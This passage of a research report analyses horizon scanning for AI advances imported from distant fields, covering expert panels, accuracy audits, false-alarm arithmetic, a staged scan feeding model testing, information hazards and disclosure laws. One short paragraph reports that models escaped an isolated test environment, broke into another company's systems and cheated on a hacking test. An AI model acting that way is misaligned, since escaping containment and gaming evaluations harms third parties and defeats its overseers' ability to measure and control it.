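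2. A facilitator sends everyone the full list, and they score each issue anonymously.

3. The facilitator keeps the highest-scoring issues, about twice as many as the final list needs. Each participant investigates about five that other people submitted, usually outside their own specialty. Non-specialists may have fewer preconceptions, and the specialists will contribute what they know anyway.

4. The group meets to discuss each issue, still without revealing who submitted it.

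5. Everyone scores the issues again individually, and the group publishes the top 15.

With 25 people, the process starts with 50 to 125 submissions, so 12% to 30% make the final list. It is also cheap, as the organisers put their annual budget at £9,000 in The Applied Ecologist's *Conservation issues on the horizon* (2019), though this presumably doesn't cover the experts' time. They add that specific issues, such as lionfish invading the Atlantic, work better than vague ones. Panels also tend to favour important issues that are already well known, so some facilitators ask participants whether they have heard of each issue and drop the familiar ones.

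The repeated scoring is useful because one expert's rating of an idea is not very reliable. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas from 0 to 10 on two occasions, typically about three weeks apart. Without telling the researchers, they gave each person one idea twice, taken from a recent paper close to that person's field. The two ratings agreed only moderately, with a reliability of 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement. One person's rating would have to change by more than 4.4 points to be confident that their opinion had changed.

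The title suggests that scientists' standards shift over time, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that individual ratings are noisy. The average rating of the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points, which was not statistically significant. The researchers' priorities, such as how much weight they gave to originality, stayed about the same. After Zhang and colleagues tuned an AI system to the first set of ratings, it seemed to pick better ideas, but the improvement disappeared when they adjusted for the change in the repeated idea's ratings. For the same reason, a scanner tuned to a single round of expert ratings could look better than it is.

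A panel can average out much of this noise. The typical random error in one person's rating was about 1.6 points. If the errors are independent, averaging two specialists' ratings reduces it to 1.1 points, and averaging 25 reduces it to 0.3. Averaging doesn't remove errors that everyone on the panel shares.

### What the panel doesn't know

Experts can submit only what they come across, and they mostly read about their own subjects. Suppose one AI researcher in 200 follows a particular branch of physics closely enough to notice a useful result. A panel of 25 AI researchers chosen at random would have only a 12% chance of including such a person. Organizers could invite physicists, but they would also need neuroscientists, statisticians, chemists and others, and would soon fill the 25 places.

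The technologies listed in a health forecast may depend on who writes it. In *Past speculations of future health technologies*, Doos, Packer and colleagues classified 685 technologies from 15 forecasting studies published between 1986 and 2010. Drugs made up 12% of the full list but 36% of the technologies forecast by research groups. Infectious disease and cancer were the most common medical targets, but the researchers couldn't tell whether these were the most promising areas or just the ones that interested the forecasters. They did not test how many of the forecasts came true.

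Some scans publicly invite suggestions from outside the panel. But the panel still decides which suggestions to keep, and experts may undervalue unfamiliar subjects, as the ratings in Gu and Krenn's study of project proposals suggested. Asking non-specialists to investigate each issue may reduce this bias, but only for issues that someone has submitted.

### An early-warning service scored like a medical test

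Britain's National Horizon Scanning Centre warned the health service about new treatments likely to have a large impact. *Assessing the accuracy of forecasting* (Simpson and colleagues, 2004) treated the centre's predictions like diagnostic test results, comparing them with experts' opinions, three to five years later, of each technology's actual impact.

| Measure | Meaning | Result | 95% confidence interval |
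|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (recall) | Share of high-impact technologies that the centre flagged | 71% | 36–92% |
| Specificity | Share of the other technologies that it left unflagged | 73% | 64–80% |
| Positive predictive value (precision) | Share of flagged technologies that had a high impact | 14% | 6–30% |
| Negative predictive value | Share of unflagged technologies that did not | 98% | 92–99% |

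The 98% is only modest evidence of skill, because a centre that never flagged anything would have been right about 94% of the time. The other figures imply that only about 6% of all the technologies had a high impact. Flagged technologies were about 2.4 times as likely to have a high impact as the technologies overall.

The sample was also small. The wide interval around the 71% sensitivity is consistent with the centre having caught five of only seven high-impact technologies. If so, one more miss would have lowered the sensitivity to 57%.

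Simpson and colleagues judged the accuracy acceptable, with two caveats. The first is that expert opinion is an imperfect standard. The second is that a warning can change the outcome, because health services use early warnings to control how quickly a technology spreads. A correct warning might then look like a false alarm. A scanner for dangerous AI capabilities would have the same problem if developers responded to its warnings by adding safeguards.

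The same accuracy would be much less useful with a lower base rate. In the earlier example, 20 of 10,000 papers that bring ideas into AI prove to matter. A panel with a sensitivity of 71% and a specificity of 73% would flag about 14 of those 20, along with nearly 2,700 others, so only about one flag in 190 would be right.

### Predicting when drugs will be approved

Health horizon scanners also need to know when a treatment will arrive. Doos, Ward and colleagues (2016), in *Accuracy of pharmaceutical company licensing predictions*, checked the predicted licensing dates that drug companies had given the British centre's successor. They examined 123 new drugs, or new uses of existing drugs, that won European approval between 2009 and 2013. They counted a prediction as accurate if it was within a month of the actual date.

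Companies correctly predicted 44% of the dates on which they would apply for approval, but only 24% (26 of 108) of the approval dates. They have some control over when they apply, but the regulator decides when to approve.

Of the 108 predictions, about 63 were made in the last two years before approval, and about 27% of those (17) were accurate. For earlier predictions, accuracy was 20% (9 of 45), and two-thirds of the earlier predictions gave a date that was too early. The abstract appears to report much greater accuracy for the last two years, at 65.4% (16 of 26), but this is a mistake. According to the results section, 65.4% is the share of all accurate predictions that were made in those two years (17 of 26).

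Being within a month is a strict test, and a health service could often plan around a larger error. But the study is also lenient, because it includes only drugs that won approval and so leaves out confident predictions of approval dates for drugs that later failed.

Even so, a drug in late development is an unusually easy target for a horizon scan. It has a name, an owner, a known purpose and a series of clinical trials, and the law limits how long the regulator can take to review it. The British scanners could ask the company about its plans and consult a database of drugs in development, and they were looking only two or three years ahead.

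A scanner for cross-field imports has none of these advantages. Physicists don't register ideas that might help AI, and before anyone has tried an idea, there is no company to ask about it. The idea may have several possible uses or none, and no regulator announces when it becomes a dangerous capability. If companies often wrongly predict when their own drugs will be approved, a panel is unlikely to predict when a physics paper will matter to AI.

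### The conservation scan after ten years

The conservation scan is closer to the problem of detecting advances from distant fields, because it looks for issues that few people know about. In *Ten years on*, Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2019) returned to the 15 topics on the first list, from 2009. They reviewed what had happened to each one, counted mentions in scientific papers and the news, and scored the topics again as a group.

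Of the 15 topics, five had become widely important, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat. Six had moderate effects, one had little effect, and three had not emerged. The precision was 33% if only the widely important topics count as successes, or 73% if those with moderate effects count too.

Some of the successes were real early warnings. When the scan's organisers surveyed major conservation organisations in 2010, about three-quarters had not heard of microplastics as an issue. When the organisers repeated the survey in 2018, awareness of every topic had risen. The scan may have contributed, but news coverage of plastic pollution probably did much more.

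This audit can't show how much better the panel did than chance, because nobody has followed a comparable list of topics the panel rejected. The audit also didn't count the important issues the panel missed, so the panel's recall is unknown. Sutherland led both the original scan and the review, and the term "moderate effects" is vague enough to allow generous scoring.

Other reviews of old lists may not measure accuracy. *Ten-year assessment of the 100 priority questions for global biodiversity conservation* used a questionnaire and a literature search to assess which questions still seemed relevant and how much research had addressed them. This helps funders find neglected subjects, but it doesn't show whether any predictions were correct.

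### Scanning for new research methods

Advances that reach AI from other fields are usually methods, such as a way to train a network, so the closest precedents are scans for new research methods. In *A scoping review of horizon scanning approaches*, O'Connor, Eastaugh and colleagues (2025) searched every field for such scans. They screened 727 records, read 47 papers in full and found only five studies that qualified, all in environmental, ecological or earth science.

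Four of the five relied at least partly on literature reviews. One of these, on protecting the oceans with genetics, also drew on interviews with about 100 experts at 60 institutions. The fifth combined expert consultation with online surveys to choose research questions for long-term studies of ecosystems.

Several of the methods that horizon scans found had come from other fields. A study of palaeontology listed machine learning and CT scanning, and one on rivers listed drones and satellites. However, both were partly reviews of methods that researchers in those fields had already begun to use. They show that specialists can describe methods their own field is already adopting from elsewhere, which is much easier than spotting a useful method before anyone in the field has tried it.

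None of the five studies clearly explained how findings were selected, and none reported plans to update or evaluate its results. The reporting was poor enough that O'Connor and colleagues had trouble deciding which studies belonged in the review. Their search found no scan of this kind with a track record that a designer of an AI scanner could use, though it may have missed similar work that doesn't use the term "horizon scanning", such as a survey of promising ideas for AI.

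### Scans that cover AI

NTI's six-monthly scans of AI and the life sciences contain explicit predictions, but most are hard to score. In the winter scan, based on interviews with 21 experts in late 2025, Teran predicted "significant improvements" in how AI agents use biological tools within 6 to 18 months, along with "much better automated labs". Readers could reasonably disagree about whether either had happened.

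One of the winter scan's predictions is hard to judge because the answer depends on what counts as a closed loop. The scan expected "closed-loop discovery systems", which design, test and refine molecules without human help, to emerge within 6 to 18 months. Teran (2026), in the spring edition of *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, reports that GPT-5 had designed and run 36,000 experiments in a closed loop at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. That could count as a success, but the spring scan also puts a similar development, in which the results also continuously retrain the biological model, two to five years away.

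The spring scan says only that the trajectory "continues largely as expected" and doesn't score the earlier predictions individually. The earliest predictions were only just coming due, and a later scan could still score them. Teran, in *A Critical Moment for AIxBio Safety and Security*, compares the scans to a weather forecast, but weather forecasters know how accurate their forecasts are because they keep checking them against the weather.

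The spring scan also shows how quickly a panel's assessment can become outdated. Its interviews closed on 1 April 2026, and the experts described recent progress in biological tools as steady refinement. A week later Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find unknown flaws in real software, and withheld it from general release. Teran had to add a section on "step-changes" in AI models. The most striking advance was in cybersecurity, which the panel had not been chosen to cover.

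Britain's Government Office for Science runs a general technology scan that draws on desk research, information from other departments, and experts in industry and academia, according to its *Helping government to understand the technologies of the future* (2025). The office recognises that a new technology is often a combination of several innovations, and an advance imported into AI from another field would also begin this way. In techUK's *Scanning the horizon for the next technology surprise* (2025), the office says it is concerned with "technology surprise", meaning disruptive developments that nobody expected.

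The Government Office for Science's best-known work on AI consists of scenarios rather than predictions. Its *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five ways AI could develop, so that officials can test whether their policies would work in each. Scenarios can be useful without coming true, so it would make little sense to score them like forecasts. The office created an earlier set in 2023, published it in April 2025 and replaced it 14 months later, after rapid progress in AI. The earlier set covered only the most capable general-purpose models, although the *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* (2025) acknowledged that many other approaches to AI exist.

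Two other British exercises cover AI. APPG AI's *AI Horizon Scanning* (2026) records a session of a parliamentary group that discussed, among other things, designs that might replace large language models, so it is closer to a search for new kinds of AI. CRANE's *Horizon scanning survey*, which is closer to a search for dangerous uses, combined a Delphi survey with workshops on technologies likely to affect cybersecurity, including machine learning. Neither exercise appears to have published a scored list of past predictions.

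A project at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a British research centre, comes closest to a scan for AI advances from distant fields. It aimed to map potential AI breakthroughs and named neuroscience and statistics as possible sources. It also looked for the questions people disagreed on most and invited AI sceptics to discuss them, which could keep a panel from agreeing too easily. However, the listed participants include philosophers, historians, ecologists, economists and lawyers, but no neuroscientists or statisticians. The centre lists a leader for the project only from 2016 to 2019, so the project may no longer be active. The centre doesn't mention any scoring of the project's past results.

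Broader scans do include scientists from possible source fields. GESDA, a Geneva foundation, asks researchers what to expect over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Its *2026 Executive Summary and Highlights* covers AI, mathematics and the brain, and suggests that brain biology could inspire AI systems that learn from less data. Such a transfer is plausible, but AI researchers have looked to the brain for ideas for decades, and the summary doesn't name a particular result to watch.

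The lack of scoring may be part of a wider problem. The OECD's *Building capacity in technology horizon scanning* examined 129 exercises from 2020 to 2025 and found that practices varied widely. It calls for robust standards and notes that early signals are hard to interpret.

### Forecasting contests

Forecasting contests are much stricter about scoring. Participants give probabilities for precisely worded questions, and the organisers score those probabilities once the answers are known. AI systems have recently caught up with skilled human forecasters. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reports that in September 2026 AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and machines and had never been won by an AI.

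In a separate comparison on the Metaculus forecasting site, ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems were statistically tied on questions from May to August 2026 (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The professionals led by only 0.26 points per question. The gap was similarly small in the spring, but a year before that it had been 20 points.

These results suggest that AI systems could help with the later steps of a scan, when a panel has to judge which candidates on its list are likely to matter. The systems could give a probability for every candidate, including the hundreds that a panel of 25 would have no time to discuss. Those probabilities could later be checked against what happened, unlike a score out of ten for "potential impact".

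Contest results are much weaker evidence of how well people find candidate advances, because someone else writes the questions. Those questions were also resolved within months, whereas an idea imported from another field can take years to prove useful. In 2015 a good forecaster might have given a useful probability that diffusion models would rival the best image generators within five years, but only if somebody had read the paper that introduced them and thought to ask.

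## What monitoring design does the evidence support?

The evidence supports monitoring mainly by testing AI models, which can reveal a dangerous capability wherever the ideas behind it came from. It also supports a small literature scan to help decide what to test for next. Ranking every new paper by novelty would probably raise thousands of false alarms for each dangerous idea it found.

### How many false alarms?

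In the study by Uzzi and colleagues, the papers most likely to become hits (the top 5% by citations) cited mostly conventional pairs of journals and some unusual ones. These papers made up 6.7% of the total, and 9.11% of them became hits. A scanner that flagged them would have a precision of 9%, a lift of 1.8, and a recall of 12% (6.7% × 9.11% / 5%).

arXiv, the largest preprint server, received a record 42,152 submissions in October 2026, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). If those papers had the same mix as the ones in the study, the scanner would flag about 2,800 of them, of which about 260 would become hits. Reading the flagged papers at half a day each would take 1,400 working days, or nearly 70 people working full-time for a month, and the scanner would still miss 88% of the hits.

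Papers that lead to dangerous capabilities ("seeds") are presumably much rarer than hits. Nobody knows how rare, but suppose one paper in 100,000 is a seed. At October's rate, arXiv would receive about 506,000 papers a year, including about five seeds. A scanner with a lift of 50 would find one seed in every 2,000 papers it flags. The table shows how many papers someone would have to read per seed under other assumptions.

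| Lift | 1 seed in 1,000 papers | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 5,000 | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 50 | 20 | 200 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| 500 | 2 | 20 | 200 | 2,000 |

If papers with dangerous ideas are ten times rarer, the scanner has to be ten times better at telling them from other papers for its flags to be equally reliable. The designer can't change how many such papers exist, but can search a narrower set in which they are more common.

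A lift of 50 is optimistic. Shi and Evans found a lift of about 5 for biomedical papers with both very surprising keywords and very surprising sources, and the British health service's expert panel achieved 2.4. Gracia's detector came close to 50, but it identified whole topics that already had papers. None of these figures applies directly here, because lift can't exceed 1 divided by the base rate. A scanner looking for the top 10% of papers can't have a lift above 10. Rarer targets allow a higher lift, but nobody has shown that a scanner of AI papers can achieve one.

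Reading 2,000 papers would take one person about four and a half years. That might be worthwhile for early warning of a catastrophe, if the reader could recognise the paper that would lead to it. This would be hard because many of the others would look just as promising. The first diffusion paper, in 2015, offered an interesting idea and some blurry pictures.

A scanner that looked only for imports from distant fields would have even fewer seeds to find. Perhaps 12% to 25% of important AI advances come from such fields. If the same share of dangerous advances does, only about one of the five seeds each year would be an import.

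### Four designs compared

Nobody seems to have run the four main designs side by side, so most of the entries below are rough estimates.

| Design | Lead time | False alarms | Cost | Main blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank all papers by novelty | Up to several years | Probably thousands per seed | Low for computing, very high for reading | Secret work, and advances that cite ordinary sources |
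| Watch the border between AI and other fields | Up to several years | Probably thousands per seed, but fewer than above | Moderate | Secret work, and advances from within AI |
| Give automated lists to an expert panel | Months to years | Perhaps a third as many as the list alone | Mostly experts' time | Whatever the list omits or the experts undervalue |
| Test models, with no literature scan | Weeks to months | Probably the fewest | High per model, but for few models | Untested models and abilities nobody thought to test |

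Monitoring the border between AI and other fields means looking for AI papers that begin to cite a work from another field that AI papers had previously ignored, and for researchers with a record in another field who post their first AI paper. Shi and Evans found that biomedical papers by teams publishing far from their usual journals were 3.5 times as likely as average to be hits. Nobody seems to have tested either signal on AI papers.

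Border watching would help mainly by reducing the number of candidates. Suppose that 10,000 of the year's 506,000 papers bring something into AI from a distant field, and that one of them is a seed. The base rate would then be one in 10,000, ten times the rate for arXiv as a whole. If using the authors' publication history to select papers raised that rate 3.5 times, about one flagged paper in 2,900 would be a seed. That is still a lot of reading, but it doesn't require a novelty score of unprecedented accuracy.

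An expert panel can remove many of the papers, but the list would still be long. The British health panel flagged 71% of the technologies that turned out to matter and 27% of the rest. Given 2,000 papers that included one seed, a panel with the same accuracy would keep about 540 false alarms and have a 71% chance of keeping the seed. The panel might do worse on imports, because researchers in Gu and Krenn's study gave lower ratings to projects from distant fields. An automated list would still help the experts, who otherwise submit only what they happen to come across.

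Testing models has a big advantage over all three kinds of literature scan because it can detect an ability wherever the idea came from, including in or near AI, where three-quarters or more of advances originate. But the warning comes late. For example, the public learned of Astra's possible cyber abilities less than four weeks before its release.

Tests can raise false alarms too. CSIS describes a study in which non-experts using an AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people using only the internet. Yet in a laboratory trial with 153 participants, models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed a multi-stage task. Someone who relied on the written test would have overestimated the immediate danger.

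Tests can also cause harm. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped from an isolated environment during a test of their hacking ability. They broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and obtained information that helped them cheat on the test.

Model testing has the strongest case of the four designs because it examines the dangerous ability directly and covers advances from every source. A literature scan can't replace testing, but it could help testers prepare earlier. If they knew that a new method might soon greatly reduce the resources needed to achieve some ability, they could have a test ready before anyone trained a model with the method.

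### A staged design

A scan that feeds into model testing could have four steps, each more expensive per idea than the one before. The quantities are illustrative.

1. Each month, a program reduces about 42,000 new papers to a list of 100.
2. Experts read the 100 papers and keep about five.
3. Engineers try out the most promising ideas, perhaps ten a year, using several different amounts of computing power.
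4. Testers prepare evaluations for the dangerous abilities that the surviving ideas might make possible.

The program in the first step should use the border signals and a surprisal score for each paper's cited sources. The score should measure how unusual those sources are for an AI paper, not for science as a whole. The program should also keep earlier candidates on file and return them to the list when new groups build on them.

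The program would flag 1,200 papers a year. With a lift of 50, the lists would contain a seed about once every 20 months, and with a lift of 20, about once every four years. The evidence for this step is that similar scores predict citations in biomedicine and physics. Expecting them to find useful imports into AI as well is a judgement that goes beyond this evidence, and expecting them to find dangerous imports goes further beyond it.

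In the second step, two people would read each paper, one from AI and one from the field that supplied the idea. At half a day per reader, 100 papers would keep about five people busy full time. They would compare each idea with a list of threat models, which are accounts of who could cause a particular harm and how. Karnofsky proposes six capabilities that could serve as a starting list:

- guiding a non-expert through making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon
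- helping a moderately resourced state build much more damaging weapons of this kind
- making professional persuasion far more cost-effective
- greatly strengthening the cyber operations of a moderately resourced state
- greatly speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable software flaws
- automating AI research or greatly accelerating it

CSIS adds that the danger depends on who is using the model, because AI supplies only some of what an actor lacks. A model that explains uranium enrichment, for example, doesn't provide centrifuges. Readers could therefore assume that the method works as well as its inventors hope, then ask which actor it would bring closer to which harm and what obstacles would remain.

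A list of specific threats could lead readers to reject general methods. The Transformer was presented in 2017 as a better way to translate sentences, and it would have matched none of the six threats. The readers' form should therefore have a separate entry for methods that could make many abilities easier to develop at once.

There is good evidence that averaging several ratings reduces random error, but none that experts can recognise a dangerous import from an early paper. The organisers could start to test whether they can by adding ten papers, chosen at random from the same candidates, to each month's list without telling the readers which they were. If readers kept the random papers as often as the others, either the program's selections or the readers' judgements would be no better than chance.

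The third step requires training models with several amounts of computation because some methods help only in large models. An advantage that grew with scale as the Transformer's did would increase about sevenfold when computation increased a thousandfold. Engineers could therefore train models with the new method and with the best existing one at four sizes, each using ten times as much computation as the last. For each method, the three smaller runs together would add only 11% to the computation used by the largest.

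The evidence for this step comes from a few changes to language models, and the tests would still miss a method that becomes useful only at scales larger than the largest test run. The tests could also speed up the development the scanner is meant to watch, because an engineer who shows that a neglected physics idea works in large models has done part of a developer's research. This step should therefore be small, and the team should agree in advance on who may see the results.

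For the fourth step, Karnofsky suggests starting from a "limit eval", the hardest test of a capability that someone could run in practice. For weapons advice, a model might have to guide an amateur through a harmless task as hard as making the weapon. Testers can then design cheaper tests of skills the model would need for the full task. A model that fails these would probably fail the limit eval too. Direct testing is well established as useful, but the claim that hints from the literature would lead to better tests is a judgement.

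The steps would have to be very effective together to justify drastic action. Raising the probability that an idea is a seed from one in 100,000 to one in ten means multiplying the odds by about 11,000. If the program multiplies them by 50 and the experts by 2.6, the engineers' experiments would have to supply a further factor of more than 80. This calculation assumes that the steps' errors are independent, but some might be shared, for instance if all the steps favour ideas whose first results look impressive. A flag from the first two steps therefore justifies a few days of reading or a draft test, but not a restriction on research.

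### Scoring the lists against chance

The organisers of such a scan should seal every list and later score it against papers drawn at random from the same candidates, as Gracia is doing with biomedical topics. In September 2026, Gracia surveyed public sources and found no commercial provider or public programme that had published an evaluation of its own past lists.

Scoring the lists by dangerous capabilities would take too long, since the scan might catch one seed every few years. The organisers could get answers sooner by using a more common outcome, counting a paper as a success if at least three unconnected AI groups publish results using its method within two years. If 5% of candidates succeed, a random list of 100 would contain about five successes and would have only about a 3% chance of containing ten or more. A scanner with a lift of 3 would find about 15 and would have a more than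 90% chance of finding at least ten. A single monthly list could therefore give a fairly clear result within two years of being sealed. It would show whether the scanner can find imports that AI researchers adopt, though not whether it can find dangerous ones.

Gracia's experience suggests three further safeguards:

- The organisers should seal the full set of candidates as well as the list, so that nobody can later choose an easier comparison.
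- They should fix the method before looking at results. In an earlier version of Gracia's test, the combination of methods that looked best in hindsight scored 88, while the same selection procedure scored 82 when run blind.
- They should check the papers just below the cut-off. One change to Gracia's detector produced the largest gain in successes, but only by pushing other real successes further down the ranking. Gracia rejected it.

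### Secret research and gaming

Scanning published papers can't detect research that companies keep secret. It could show that a physicist had joined an AI company and stopped publishing, but not what the physicist was working on. The only realistic warnings about secret research come from model tests, disclosure and employees who speak up.

People could also game the scanner once they knew how it worked, by adding references to distant fields or leaving them out. Border signals are harder to fake, but a company could still ask a colleague who works in AI to submit the paper. Keeping the exact formula secret would make gaming harder, though it would prevent outsiders from checking the scanner. The organisers could compromise by sealing the formula with each list and publishing it when they score the list.

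### The flood of AI-written papers

The growth in submissions makes false alarms worse. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, partly because AI tools make papers faster to write. If the number of important ideas stayed the same, the base rate would have roughly halved in two years. Avasthi (2026) reports that submissions to arXiv's main AI category grew more than sixfold over the same period. AI may also help researchers find more important ideas, in which case the base rate would fall less, or not at all.

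Language models could make novelty scores in particular less reliable, because an author can use them to quickly produce a paper that combines any two fields, such as fluid dynamics and chatbots, whether or not the combination is useful. This is another reason to wait for unconnected groups to build on a paper, although automated authors could eventually imitate that too.

On 1 October 2026, arXiv began limiting each submitter to two papers a month. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Submissions still rose by 4% in October. The limit applies to a paper's submitter, not to all its authors, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round it by taking turns submitting.

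These limits also affect what a scanner can find. Avasthi objects that the amount of science entering the record now depends on how much time human moderators have. A researcher with three results in one month may have to hold one back or post it somewhere the scanner doesn't cover. Rejected papers also count towards the limit, which could discourage people from submitting unusual work. SocArXiv, a social science server, went further and turned away papers about AI models for about three months from November 2025 to relieve its moderators, according to its director (Cohen, 2026). A scanner should therefore cover several servers and record rule changes, since a sudden drop in papers may only reflect a new policy.

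Filtering out AI-written papers wouldn't solve the problem. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* attributes the unreliability of detection to the constant replacement of old models. Filtering would also remove some good ideas, because researchers use AI to write up real results too.

### Should the lists be public?

A public list of ideas that might lead to dangerous AI could help people who want to cause harm. *Types of information hazards* summarises the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2011 classification. Specific data such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus can be hazardous, and so can a general idea without details. Drawing attention to an idea can also increase the risk. This is the main problem with a scanner's lists, because the papers on them are already public. A list with a lift of 50 would save a malicious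 reader 98% of the searching, as it does for the scanner's staff.

*Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* warns that even citing a public hazard makes dangerous details a little easier to find. The author, Kevin Esvelt, left out some citations for this reason.

Other scanners have published lists on dangerous subjects. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* (Kemp, Adam and colleagues, 2020) listed 20 priority issues, which ranged from the "promising to the petrifying", according to *Experts 'scan horizon' to help prepare governments for next major biosecurity threat* (2021). A list of broad issues can help governments prepare without telling a malicious reader which paper to open. The lists in a staged scan would be riskier because they would name individual papers.

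In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) recommend thinking about hazards before research begins, considering how much the information would help good and bad actors, and disclosing it in the way that most disadvantages bad actors. A scanner could follow this advice by publishing its methods, scores and the broad areas it watches, while showing the named papers only to model testers and a few officials. For AI, the most likely misuse of a leaked list may be commercial. Few malicious individuals can afford to train a large model, but a developer could use the list as free research suggestions.

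A scanner could reveal a sealed list one entry at a time if each entry had its own cryptographic fingerprint, as in Gracia's two most recent lists. Those fingerprints also include a random string. Without it, someone could compute the fingerprints of likely topics and look for a match, much as someone guessed the title of Anthropic's lattice paper from its hash. An independent auditor could score the entries that are too hazardous to publish.

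### What disclosure laws add

Two American states have passed laws that could reveal some of what happens inside AI companies. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework that explains how they identify and manage such risks. When they release a model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments.

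The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same thresholds as California's law, and the codified version (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. The biggest difference for a scanner is the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident. California gives developers 15 days after discovery, while New York gives them 72 hours from when they conclude, or have good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred. Both require notice within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

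Neither law requires a developer to report a research idea. The introduction to SB 53 mentions a need to "track the frontier of artificial intelligence research", but the law's duties concern models, risk assessments and incidents. A company would not have to tell either state if it adapted a method from a physics paper and showed in small experiments that it works.

A worrying test result isn't necessarily an incident either. Both laws limit critical safety incidents to certain kinds of actual harm and to cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. If a company found in its laboratory that a model was very good at designing weapons, that alone would not trigger the 15-day or 72-hour deadline.

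The most useful provision for early warning probably is the one requiring large developers to send each state a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Officials could learn about a dangerous ability before the model's release. But these summaries are exempt from public-records laws, so an independent scanner wouldn't see them. Developers may also remove trade secrets from the documents they publish, which would usually include a valuable new training method.

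SB 53 also protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public safety, but only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher who imports a method from another field and realises it is dangerous might not be covered.

The laws are therefore relevant mainly to the last two stages of an import's path, when a developer trains a large model and when an ability appears. University research and small experiments almost never reach 10²⁶ operations, and New York also exempts academic research at its accredited universities.

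A literature scan could still help the states keep their laws up to date. California's Department of Technology must consider scientific literature when it reviews the definition of a frontier model each year from 2027. New York's new AI office must publish a yearly report from 2028 and may recommend changes to the law. Suppose engineers in the third step of the scan found that an imported method cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of ten. A model trained with 10²⁵ operations could then do what used to require 10²⁶, but neither law would cover it. The states would have a reason to lower the threshold before anyone trained such a model.
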